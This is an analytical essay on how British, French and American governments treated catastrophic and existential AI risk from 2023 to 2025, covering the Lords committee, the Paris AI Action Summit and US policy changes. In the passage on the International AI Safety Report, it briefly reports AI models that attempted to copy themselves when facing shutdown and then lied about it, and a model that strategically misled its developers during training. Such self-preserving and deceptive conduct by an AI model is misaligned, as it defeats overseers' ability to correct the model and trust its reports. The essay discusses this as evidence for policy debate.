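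Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of Cohere, came closest of the witnesses to calling the concern exaggerated. He did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". According to UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing, Baroness Stowell had asked him where large language models belonged in the debate about existential risk, so his answer did not have to cover AI in general. Russell largely agreed with him about language models, saying that they were not on the direct path to superintelligence, by which he meant AI far more capable than people, but that they were "a piece of the puzzle". Blunsom also told the committee that his company builds and sells these models.

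Owen Larter of Microsoft also offered reassurance, anticipating a "further maturation of AI safety" in the coming years. The committee wrote that it hoped concerns would decline as people came to understand the technology better. It may be right, but neither its hope nor Larter's expectation is evidence that the danger is small now.

The committee was sometimes careless with sources. It dismissed "sci-fi scenarios of a robot apocalypse" as implausible in half a sentence. Its only citation there was a technical survey of language models, and the web address it gave belongs to a different paper. But it handled the opposing case far better than the French commission did. It cited the extinction statement correctly and questioned one of the statement's signatories in public.

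The committee also took some of Russell's advice. He noted that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which AI developers could not do. He said that companies were trying to add safety to finished systems instead of designing safe ones, and that this "just does not work". The committee then recommended that the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, find ways to encourage developers to build systems that are "safe by design".

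### Rebalancing and regulatory capture

The committee's other main message was that existential risk "must not distract" the government from opportunities and more immediate harms. This judgement about priorities depends on a factual claim that such a distraction was happening. The committee cited a lawyer at Clifford Chance, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the company Kairoi for that claim. It did not identify any work on bias or fraud that had stopped because officials were thinking about extinction.

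The Lords committee's history of government policy in 2023 is better evidence. In March the government announced a taskforce to build up British AI capabilities. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, while the work on adopting AI in public services stayed in the ministry. Meanwhile, the government disbanded two advisory bodies with broader interests, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, said the government had pivoted into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The committee agreed and asked ministers to "recalibrate" their rhetoric and attention.

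McLean disagreed, telling the committee that only the public rhetoric had changed and that the work itself was still balanced. Government spending supports her. In the government's reply to the committee, Donelan (2024) put investment in computing infrastructure at £1.5 billion and in the AI Safety Institute at £100 million. These figures don't refute Hall, because a government can spend far more on computing and still talk too much about safety, but they suggest that the imbalance was mostly in speeches and ministers' time.

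The committee gave two reasons for rebalancing. First, it argued that Britain could not lead on safety without companies and universities that attract skilled people. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told it that the skills needed for AI safety often come from building commercial models. This is plausible, and it would be true even if existential risk were high. Second, the committee feared that Britain would fall behind its competitors and become "strategically dependent" on foreign technology firms. The French commission had made almost the same argument. The Lords had no budget to defend, so a worry about national decline can evidently arise without a financial interest. They too wanted more computing power and more support for start-ups, and they asked the government to explore a "sovereign" British language model.

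The committee was much more alert to company influence than the French commission was. It concluded that the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve a favoured group of companies instead of the public, was "real and growing". One cause is lobbying, and another is that officials with little technical knowledge rely on a small circle of industry experts. The committee wanted government departments to have outsiders challenge their policies before adopting them, and to measure how new rules affect competition.

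The Lords committee closely examined a conflict of interest involving Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute and had invested extensively in AI businesses. It found no suggestion that his investments were linked to his appointment or to the government's turn towards safety. It still asked for a public statement, within six months of any such appointment, confirming that the appointee had dealt with their conflicts.

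The committee knew that companies might gain from either understating or exaggerating risk, but most of the warnings it quoted were about large developers that could use talk of catastrophe to keep smaller rivals out. One came from Andreessen Horowitz, which warned of a "government-protected cartel" built on "speculative claims of AI risk". The firm invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules, but the committee cited it again, without comment, as a source for the view that existential risk was a distraction.

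The committee still thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises in the long term. It recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, with legal powers to suspend a release or recall a model. It also asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how AI development could lead to catastrophe and what the warning signs would be. These measures would also help against existential risk, so the committee's recommendations were much less dismissive of that risk than its summary was.

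### The government's reply

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied on 17 April 2024. She reprinted the committee's summary, including the sentence that called existential concerns exaggerated, but in her section on risk she neither accepted nor disputed that claim. She wrote that the government took its responsibility for reducing AI risks, including catastrophic ones, "very seriously". The government was still working on these risks despite the committee's verdict. Officials were compiling a register of AI risks that would cover catastrophic and immediate harms, and the first stage of the AI Safety Institute's testing would examine misuse, harm to society and loss of control.

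Donelan was more cautious than the committee about mandatory rules. She agreed that "some binding measures" would ultimately be necessary for the most capable models, but said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks better. The committee wanted the power to stop a model's release even though it had called existential fears exaggerated, while the government, which had not called them exaggerated, preferred to wait.

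She also told the committee that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had endorsed the government's approach. The committee had just warned of regulatory capture, so these endorsements may not have fully reassured it.

The argument that followed was about other issues, such as copyright and market competition. Stowell (2024) was pleased that the government agreed with the committee on "stakes, trends and overarching approach". UK Parliament's notice of her letter, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, led with copyright and competition, and quoted her description of the government's copyright work as "inadequate and deteriorating". The committee's remit is the media, digital and creative industries, which probably explains much of how it ranked the dangers.

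Lord Strasburger was less calm than the committee. When the House of Lords debated its report on 21 November 2024, he praised it as thorough but said he was "deeply worried" about the "breakneck pace" of development, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

### The French science office

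One week after that debate, OPECST met in Paris to examine its own report, "ChatGPT, and after?", which the leaderships of both chambers of the French parliament had requested in July 2023. The minutes, OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), name the report's rapporteurs as Alexandre Sabatou, a member of the National Assembly, and two senators, Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin. The office had heard the French commission's co-chairs in March, during the study.

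OPECST's official summary, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), opens by saying, in an echo of the Communist Manifesto, that the spectre of AI is haunting the world and feeds irrational anxieties as much as excessive expectations. This is poor evidence that the office discounted existential risk, because the sentence does not name the anxieties. The two fantasies that the office's chairman had complained of at the March hearing were both economic. People can also be irrationally afraid of something dangerous, so calling a fear irrational does not show how likely the feared event is.

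The Lords had named existential risk and put dates on their forecast. The French sentence contains no probability or date that events could contradict, and in it the French office mocks inflated hopes as well as fears. The sentence sets a tone but does not make a finding about extinction or decide priorities.

In its report, the office compared France's AI strategy with nearly 20 others and analysed around ten projects for global AI governance, according to SCAI's *Parliamentary report* (2024), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre. It made 18 recommendations, five of them for France to support at the Paris summit in February 2025. It also wrote that AI needed democratic control, meaning control of an increasingly political technology rather than of machines that might escape.

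A little over a year after the office adopted the report, a speaker at another OPECST meeting said that it had anticipated some later developments, but that others were arriving faster than the office had imagined. The office now needed to understand reasoning models, among other developments. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The speaker was admitting that the office had misjudged the speed of AI, not its dangers.

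## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

France hosted the third summit in the series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. President Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Macron had asked Anne Bouverot to organise it in early 2024, when she was still finishing the AI Commission's report. Governments had begun the series to discuss catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems, but in Paris they talked mostly about adoption and investment.

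### How a safety summit became an action summit

The French called their meeting the AI Action Summit rather than the AI Safety Summit, the name the British had used. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, "action" meant getting people to adopt AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, compared with about 100 people from 30 countries admitted to the British summit.

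France had chosen this direction long before the summit. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), another Washington think tank, wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks of frontier AI to promote its own vision of AI governance. Donald Trump won the American presidential election four months later, so his return to office cannot explain the change. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to the French AI Commission, which it read as suggesting that talk of extreme risks helped to justify rules that would keep newcomers out and favour the big American companies. It also wrote that the commission "largely dismisses the risks as hype", which is a little too strong, because although the commission called existential threats hypothetical, it also asked for vigilance.

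The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trusted AI, and global governance. Safety came under trusted AI, alongside disinformation, ethics and discrimination. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, they promised to address cybersecurity and the "serious risks" of malicious use, and to take stock of companies' existing safety commitments, but did not mention AI systems escaping human control. Martin Tisné, a member of the French commission who ran the public interest track, wrote that "society must remain in control", but he was talking about who makes collective choices and who benefits from them.

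The French commission had wanted France to use this summit to lay the foundations of a World AI Organization with binding powers, its boldest proposal for controlling advanced AI. Eleven months later the summit's organisers, who included the commission's co-chair, wrote in the press kit that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and proposed instead to coordinate the existing initiatives.

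### What the hosts said about extreme risks

Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who work on AI risk management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies extreme risks from AI, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that delegates were told from the opening address onwards they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

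Bouverot had used the same contrast in the press kit, where she said she wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". She explained the idea to French deputies on 5 February, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). She said that the more people understand AI and experiment with it, the more they see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks, and the less they fear it. She also told them that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Google's head of public policy in France, whom the committee had invited to the same session, said it was urgent for businesses to adopt the technology.

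Bouverot was probably right that using AI makes people less afraid of it. But using a chatbot to draft letters for a year teaches someone very little about whether engineers could control a much more capable system, and inexperience cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio were afraid.

She did not deny that AI had risks, but she said in an interview carried by The News International that the organisers did not want to spend their time "talking only about the risks", because the opportunities were real too. Shortly before the summit, she was asked about the possibility that an AI system might escape human control, which the British agenda had included and hers had not. She replied that there was no evidence of that risk at present. She thought people had been carried away by new tools such as ChatGPT at the time of the Bletchley summit.

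Macron said less about the subject than Bouverot did. In his editorial for the press kit he named risks to reliable information, people's rights and equal access. His speech at the end of the first day was about talent, data centres, nuclear electricity and faster permits (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, published by the French government). He did not mention catastrophic risks or loss of control. He was speaking largely to investors and put off discussing "smart regulation" until the next day, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believed. But the speech fits the mood of the event. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, telling the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

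### The €109 billion

Macron's main announcement was that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years. In his speech he called it private money, both French and foreign. In the *Le Monde* article *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés*, Piquard (2025) explained that most of it was for data centres and listed the largest public pledges.

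| Who pledged | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | €30–50 billion | A data-centre campus, location not yet known |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion by 2030 | Mainly a very large data centre at Cambrai |
| Bpifrance, the French public investment bank | €10 billion by 2029 | The wider AI sector |
| Iliad, a French telecoms group | €3 billion | Mostly data centres |
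| Mistral AI | "Several billion" | Its own data centre near Paris |

The pledges other than Mistral's add up to between €63 billion and €83 billion. They include money from Bpifrance, which the French state partly owns, so either Macron left that money out of his total or the total was not entirely private. If he left it out, the other three pledges come to between €53 billion and €73 billion, and Mistral and smaller investors had to supply the rest. The total was therefore credible as a sum of promises, but it depended heavily on a single Emirati project that had no site.

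Macron compared the total with Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in January. France has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so the two sums are similar per person, but Stargate was only one American project. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Wildeford also pointed out that nobody had said over how many years the French money would arrive or exactly how investors would spend it. Wildeford was very critical of the summit but still thought the investment was good for France and for competition.

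Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had sat on the French commission, benefited again at the summit. Mensch spoke there and urged Europeans to adopt AI faster. Macron announced a deal between Mistral and the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën, and told European companies to "buy European". Andrea Miotti, who runs a campaign group against existential risk from AI, had complained beforehand that France seemed to be turning a safety summit into a trade fair. Like the French commission, the hosts had an economic reason to say little about extinction, whatever they privately believed.

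### The first International AI Safety Report

If the organisers wanted to rely on science rather than science fiction, the *International AI Safety Report* was available to them. At Bletchley, governments had commissioned it to review what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired it and about 100 experts worked on it. Thirty countries, including France, backed it, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The experts presented an interim version in Seoul and published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the leaders met in Paris.

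The International AI Safety Report was meant to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI, including its abilities, its risks and ways to reduce them, but not to recommend policies. It covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as risks linked to extinction, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

The International AI Safety Report described broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control. Researchers disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report was just as uncertain about the speed of progress, which it said could range from slow to extremely rapid.

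Most experts agreed with Bouverot if she meant that no existing system could escape human control, but she was wrong if she meant that no one had observed anything that made a future escape more likely. In December 2024 Apollo Research had told several models in a fictional scenario that they faced shutdown, and some tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. In the same month Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. This evidence was weak, because the scenarios were artificial and the attempts at copying failed, but it concerned the behaviour that had worried people at Bletchley.

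Bouverot also said that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. Doing so would have meant telling the leaders that scientists were split over loss of control in the coming years, as described in the report their own governments had commissioned.

The report received a marginal place instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that people discussed it in "a back room", and Wildeford wrote that the organisers had left it to one of many side events, though CSIS called Bengio himself "omnipresent" at those events. In the press kit, the organisers had credited Bletchley with starting work on a "solid scientific consensus" and said it was now time for technical solutions and common standards. But the scientists had not reached a consensus on the most serious risk.

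### What the statement kept and left out

The summit ended with a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its signatories' priorities were to reduce digital divides, make AI open and trustworthy, encourage innovation while avoiding market concentration, improve work, make AI sustainable, and coordinate AI governance. They also welcomed a new platform for public interest AI, an observatory of AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

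The summit's statement had one paragraph on safety, three sentences long. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories accepted that benefiting from AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", the only risk the paragraph named.

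At Bletchley, 28 countries had warned of catastrophic harm and of problems in controlling AI. The Paris statement does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "control", and it does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*. The word "existential" is also absent, as it was at Bletchley. CSIS slightly overstated the change when it suggested that AI safety had disappeared from the official documents. The signatories used the words "safe" and "safety" several times, but no longer connected them with the dangers that had first brought governments together.

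The statement's limit to civil uses of AI does not justify its omission of catastrophic harm. According to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), previous summits had the same limit. Those summits still addressed catastrophic harm, which civil systems could cause, for example if a commercial chatbot helped a terrorist make a pathogen.

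The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, including China, India and France, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories and Climate Action, an organisation that reports on environmental policy, counted 63, perhaps because some countries signed late. Of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris. The other six were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

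### Why Washington and London refused

The United States objected mostly to things the French wanted in the statement. According to CSIS, the US delegation reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral institutions and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, so it is very unlikely that Washington refused to sign because it considered the safety paragraph too weak.

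The Americans may have helped to keep the paragraph short. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for a Brussels think tank, wrote that they objected to any reference to existential risk, the environment or a role for the United Nations. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a similar report in *The Times*. If so, the French refused two of the three demands. The signatories of the final text praised several United Nations initiatives and made the environment a priority, which probably lost them America's signature. The text does not mention existential risk. France does not seem to have fought to include it, and probably needed little persuading to leave it out, since a draft that had leaked by the first morning made only a passing reference to the aims of Bletchley.

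Britain's explanation was very different. A government spokesperson said the statement did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Among the summit's critics, Wildeford called this explanation "apt", and Campos and Touzet thought it could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

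Britain may have refused to sign the statement partly because it was too weak on the dangers of AI, but the government's public explanation is too brief to show how much this mattered. Its spokesperson mentioned national security but not loss of control or extinction. British ministers also had good reasons to stay close to the new American administration. A few days after the summit, they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

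### The thresholds promised in Seoul

Many of the companies that had voluntarily promised safety frameworks in Seoul published them in time for the Paris summit. Wildeford welcomed new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and noted that every leading company spending billions of dollars on AI now had one.

Mistral, however, had made the promise and published no framework. Wildeford complained that nobody seemed to care.

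The frameworks also varied in how much they committed a company to. Wildeford thought most of them still lacked clear thresholds, good enough tests for when a model had crossed them, and a plan for what to do then. A summit would have been a good occasion to press for these, but according to CSIS, none of the companies presented its framework at the main event, and they used the stage to show new products. Ó hÉigeartaigh described presentations that the participating organisations had hurriedly arranged themselves in hotels around Paris. According to the press kit, the summit would take stock of the commitments, and Bouverot argued that companies already had plenty of them and that the task was to make them compatible.

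Governments did worse than the companies at keeping their Seoul commitments. The Paris statement contains none of the shared risk thresholds that 27 nations had promised to develop, and gives no date for agreeing on them.

### The critics and the organisers' defence

Stuart Russell, who had given evidence to the Lords committee, thought France was downgrading safety to signal that it would not put obligations on companies. Bengio said researchers could no longer dismiss AI escaping human control as science fiction, even though they disagreed about how likely it was. He wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle, which means taking preventive measures before scientists are certain of a danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement.

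Amodei's company makes AI models and presents itself as unusually careful, so he had something to gain from a summit about safety. Bengio had chaired the report that the organisers pushed aside. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, feared instead that a false urgency about an AI arms race would put industry ahead of the public. They were objecting to the turn to investment, and someone who dismissed existential risk could agree with them.

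Bouverot said the organisers were broadening the conversation, and this was a serious defence. In the press kit they pointed out that 119 countries took part in none of the main international AI initiatives, while only seven took part in all of them. Those 119 countries will have to live with whatever the leading companies build, and Bletchley had given them little say. The organisers had also consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations.

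Some researchers agreed that the earlier summits had neglected present harms. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had attended the Bletchley summit, considered its focus on existential risk a real problem. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said the focus on existential risk had overshadowed other concerns and given policymakers little they could act on. A commentary in Tech Policy Press celebrated the end of "AI safety", describing it as a vague term that let politicians respond to science-fiction fears without endorsing them.

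The Paris organisers did put some neglected subjects on the agenda. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, criticised much about the event but thought it had permanently established AI's own sustainability as an issue in international politics. The new foundation for public interest AI began with about $400 million, a useful sum but less than half a per cent of the investment that Macron announced.

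The defence is weaker on present harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of them was also "notably muted". CSIS noted that when Macron described a European model of AI, he talked about copyright, creativity and protecting children instead of fundamental rights and safety, which the EU had emphasised since 2020. If the hosts had cut extreme risks to make room for bias and fraud, one would expect those subjects to have dominated the main hall, but investment took up much of it.

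Inviting more countries did not require dropping loss of control from the agenda. People in Kenya or Indonesia would suffer from an AI catastrophe too, and their governments had accepted the Bletchley text. Campos and Touzet mentioned a proposal to give future summits two tracks, one on frontier AI and one on its benefits for the public. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed and argued that a single summit on everything would achieve little and that extreme risks need a separate, smaller forum. This is perhaps the best argument for what France did, but it holds only if somebody sets up the smaller forum, and nobody in Paris did.

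### A choice of agenda

The summit produced no official finding about existential risk. The signatories did not estimate its probability or deny that AI could escape control, and the hosts published no study that contradicted Bengio's report. The slogan about science fiction implied that some fears were baseless but did not identify them. Bouverot came closest to a finding when she said in an interview that there was no evidence of the risk at present, but she gave no reason or time frame.

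Wildeford noted that France's new national institute for evaluating AI was mainly a joint programme of existing bodies with no new funding. The French hosts ranked extreme risks low and dropped the terms for them, while the experts who had examined these risks for 30 governments had left the question open. Anyone who lowers their estimate of existential risk because of the summit is reacting to the hosts' mainly economic priorities.

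India largely kept this choice when it hosted the next summit in February 2026. It called the meeting the AI Impact Summit, organised it around "people, planet and progress", and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes.

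## The removal of safety language from US federal AI policy in 2025

By the time Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit, President Trump had revoked the main American policy on the dangers of advanced AI. Over the next six months, his administration changed the instructions for government research partners, renamed the US AI Safety Institute and published a national AI plan. The government's vocabulary changed much more than its testing of AI models, although one important safeguard disappeared.

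### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In his introduction to the list, Trump complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but gave no reason that concerned AI.

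Trump had decided to revoke Biden's order long before he took office. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and to support AI development rooted in free speech and "human flourishing". This promise came six months before Trump's officials took office, so it could not have resulted from a new assessment of the technology by them.

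The White House replaced Biden's order on 23 January with *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and made it national policy to strengthen "America's global AI dominance". He told three senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. He told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that obstructed the new policy. Trump did not mention catastrophic risks in either of his orders, so he did not say that they were improbable.

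The revocation still affected those risks. It ended developers' duty to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, a duty Trump did not replace. This was probably the most serious setback of 2025 for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because officials can do little about a dangerous training run they don't know about. The reasons Trump gave, ideology and obstacles to innovation, had no bearing on whether the danger was real.

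Some related policies survived. Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. When the White House notified Congress of the revocation in March 2025, Trump wrote that this emergency remained in effect. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also stayed open. It had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

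### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion spent on AI worldwide in 2028, and he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

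His main argument about safety was that the loudest demands for regulation very often come from companies that already dominate the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The Lords committee had asked the same question, and it is a good one, because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot.

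Knowing whether a company would profit from safety rules does not show whether advanced AI is dangerous, because a company can also profit from rules against a real danger. Vance also did not account for people with no market position to protect, such as the university scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

Vance used the word "safety" loosely. His examples of what had gone wrong were image generators that depicted George Washington as black, European rules on misinformation, and attempts to control what people may read and say. None concerned an AI system that escapes control or helps someone make a weapon, so someone who heard only this speech could conclude that AI safety was mostly about political bias in chatbots.

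Speaking about jobs, he predicted that AI "will never replace human beings". He gave no time frame, and his only evidence was the claim that the most immediate uses of AI mostly supplement workers.

He came closer to the subject at the end of the speech. He had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and he compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse by terrorists or hostile states but not loss of control, because a sword does nothing unless somebody picks it up, whereas some of the scientists who signed the extinction statement feared what AI systems might do by themselves.

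Vance then said that not all safety concerns should "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He ranked safety below opportunity but did not claim that the danger was small.

### New instructions for NIST's research partners

The AI Safety Institute worked with a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. When NIST first sought members, it invited "all organizations interested in AI safety" that could contribute. In March 2025 the members received a reworded research agreement, according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED report reprinted by EMEA Tribune.

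The new agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that NIST expected of members. NIST also removed work on tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material, which can help people recognise deepfakes. It instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

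The last part of that request comes almost word for word from Trump's order of 23 January. NIST was adjusting its language to the president's policy, and WIRED did not report any new finding about the risks. Most of the deleted terms concerned discrimination and misinformation, and only "AI safety" could cover extinction or loss of control.

It is harder to tell how much this changed the research. A scientist who studied whether models deceive their users could sign the new agreement and continue, since none of the reported changes prohibited the work. But researchers depend on the government's goodwill, and a cautious one might choose a different topic after seeing "AI safety" disappear from the list. The change on synthetic content was more specific, because NIST removed actual tasks.

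### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute itself seemed in danger for a while. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and reporters learned that NIST might dismiss about 500 recent hires. The institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were recent hires. According to Fortune (2025), deep cuts to the institute would not fit well with the stated views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing.

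In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

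He did not say which regulations he meant. They cannot have been the institute's own, because it had no power to regulate and tested models only with their developers' consent. The complaint better fits the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, but Trump had ended that in January.

National security was also the main justification for the new centre. Lutnick promised in the same statement that commercial AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". His department asked CAISI to test models for capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

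Lutnick could consistently believe that Biden's officials had used national security as a pretext and that AI-assisted weapons were a serious threat. But Biden's Order 14110 had also named cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. If those dangers were real enough for CAISI to study, they were not just a pretext when the previous administration studied them. Lutnick mentioned every danger on Biden's list except the evasion of human control.

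Loss of control can be a "demonstrable" risk in the same sense as biological risk. No AI system had permanently escaped human control, but nobody had caused a pandemic with AI's help either. Evaluators demonstrate a biological risk by showing in a test that a model gives dangerous advice, and they can also test whether a model deceives its overseers or copies itself to another computer. Apollo Research had run tests of this kind in December 2024. Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks began with "such as", so CAISI was free to run them too.

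The US Department of Commerce told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden weakness or trigger that lets an attacker change what a system does. The methods for finding one in a Chinese model could also help detect deception in an American model, but the department did not ask for that.

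The department also gave CAISI the job of representing American interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This job can conflict with testing, because a body that argues against foreign rules for American models has a reason to understate any serious dangers it finds in them. The French commission had a similar conflict.

### Why Britain renamed its institute

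Britain had dropped the word "safety" first, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. The UK government said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation spread with AI, Fortune reported. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

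The deletions were similar to those in Washington, and ministers may have made them partly with the Trump administration in mind. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and its researchers continued to study loss of control. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

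A government can therefore remove "safety" from an institute's name and still spend more on preventing AI from escaping human control. Lutnick's statement was less reassuring than Britain's because he presented the change as freeing innovators. Both governments still kept a team that tested the most capable models, and both said weapons and cyberattacks were worth testing for.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

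The White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The text is in AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's first recommendations were to remove regulations that hinder AI, to consider withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations of companies. The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

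The White House also ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. This suggests that the order was meant more to make a political point than to correct the document.

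None of the three subjects has much to do with extinction, so a person who expected AI to kill everyone within ten years could have accepted all these deletions without changing their mind.

In the recommendations themselves, the White House did not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". But it made an admission that many AI safety researchers would have been happy to write:

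> Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood.

The White House said that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes AI systems hard to predict. It therefore recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against attempts to make a system fail. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The government would also invite academics to a hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems.

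The White House included research on interpretability, control and robustness in *America's AI Action Plan* mainly because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake". The research could also help scientists who are afraid of losing control of AI, because they too need to know what a model will do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the passages on this research and placed them "at the heart" of the plan. That description is generous, since the research has one of 15 headings in the first of the plan's three parts, according to the plan's official page, and the White House did not attach a sum of money to it.

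The White House was more direct about weapons. It wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", naming cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks. The White House also wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could keep up. It did not say how likely an attack was, but it went further than the French commission by calling the risks new and near.

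The White House still supported some safety regulation, and it preferred binding rules on biology. Laboratories can order custom-made genetic material from specialist companies, and a terrorist might try to do the same. The White House wanted every research institution with federal funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

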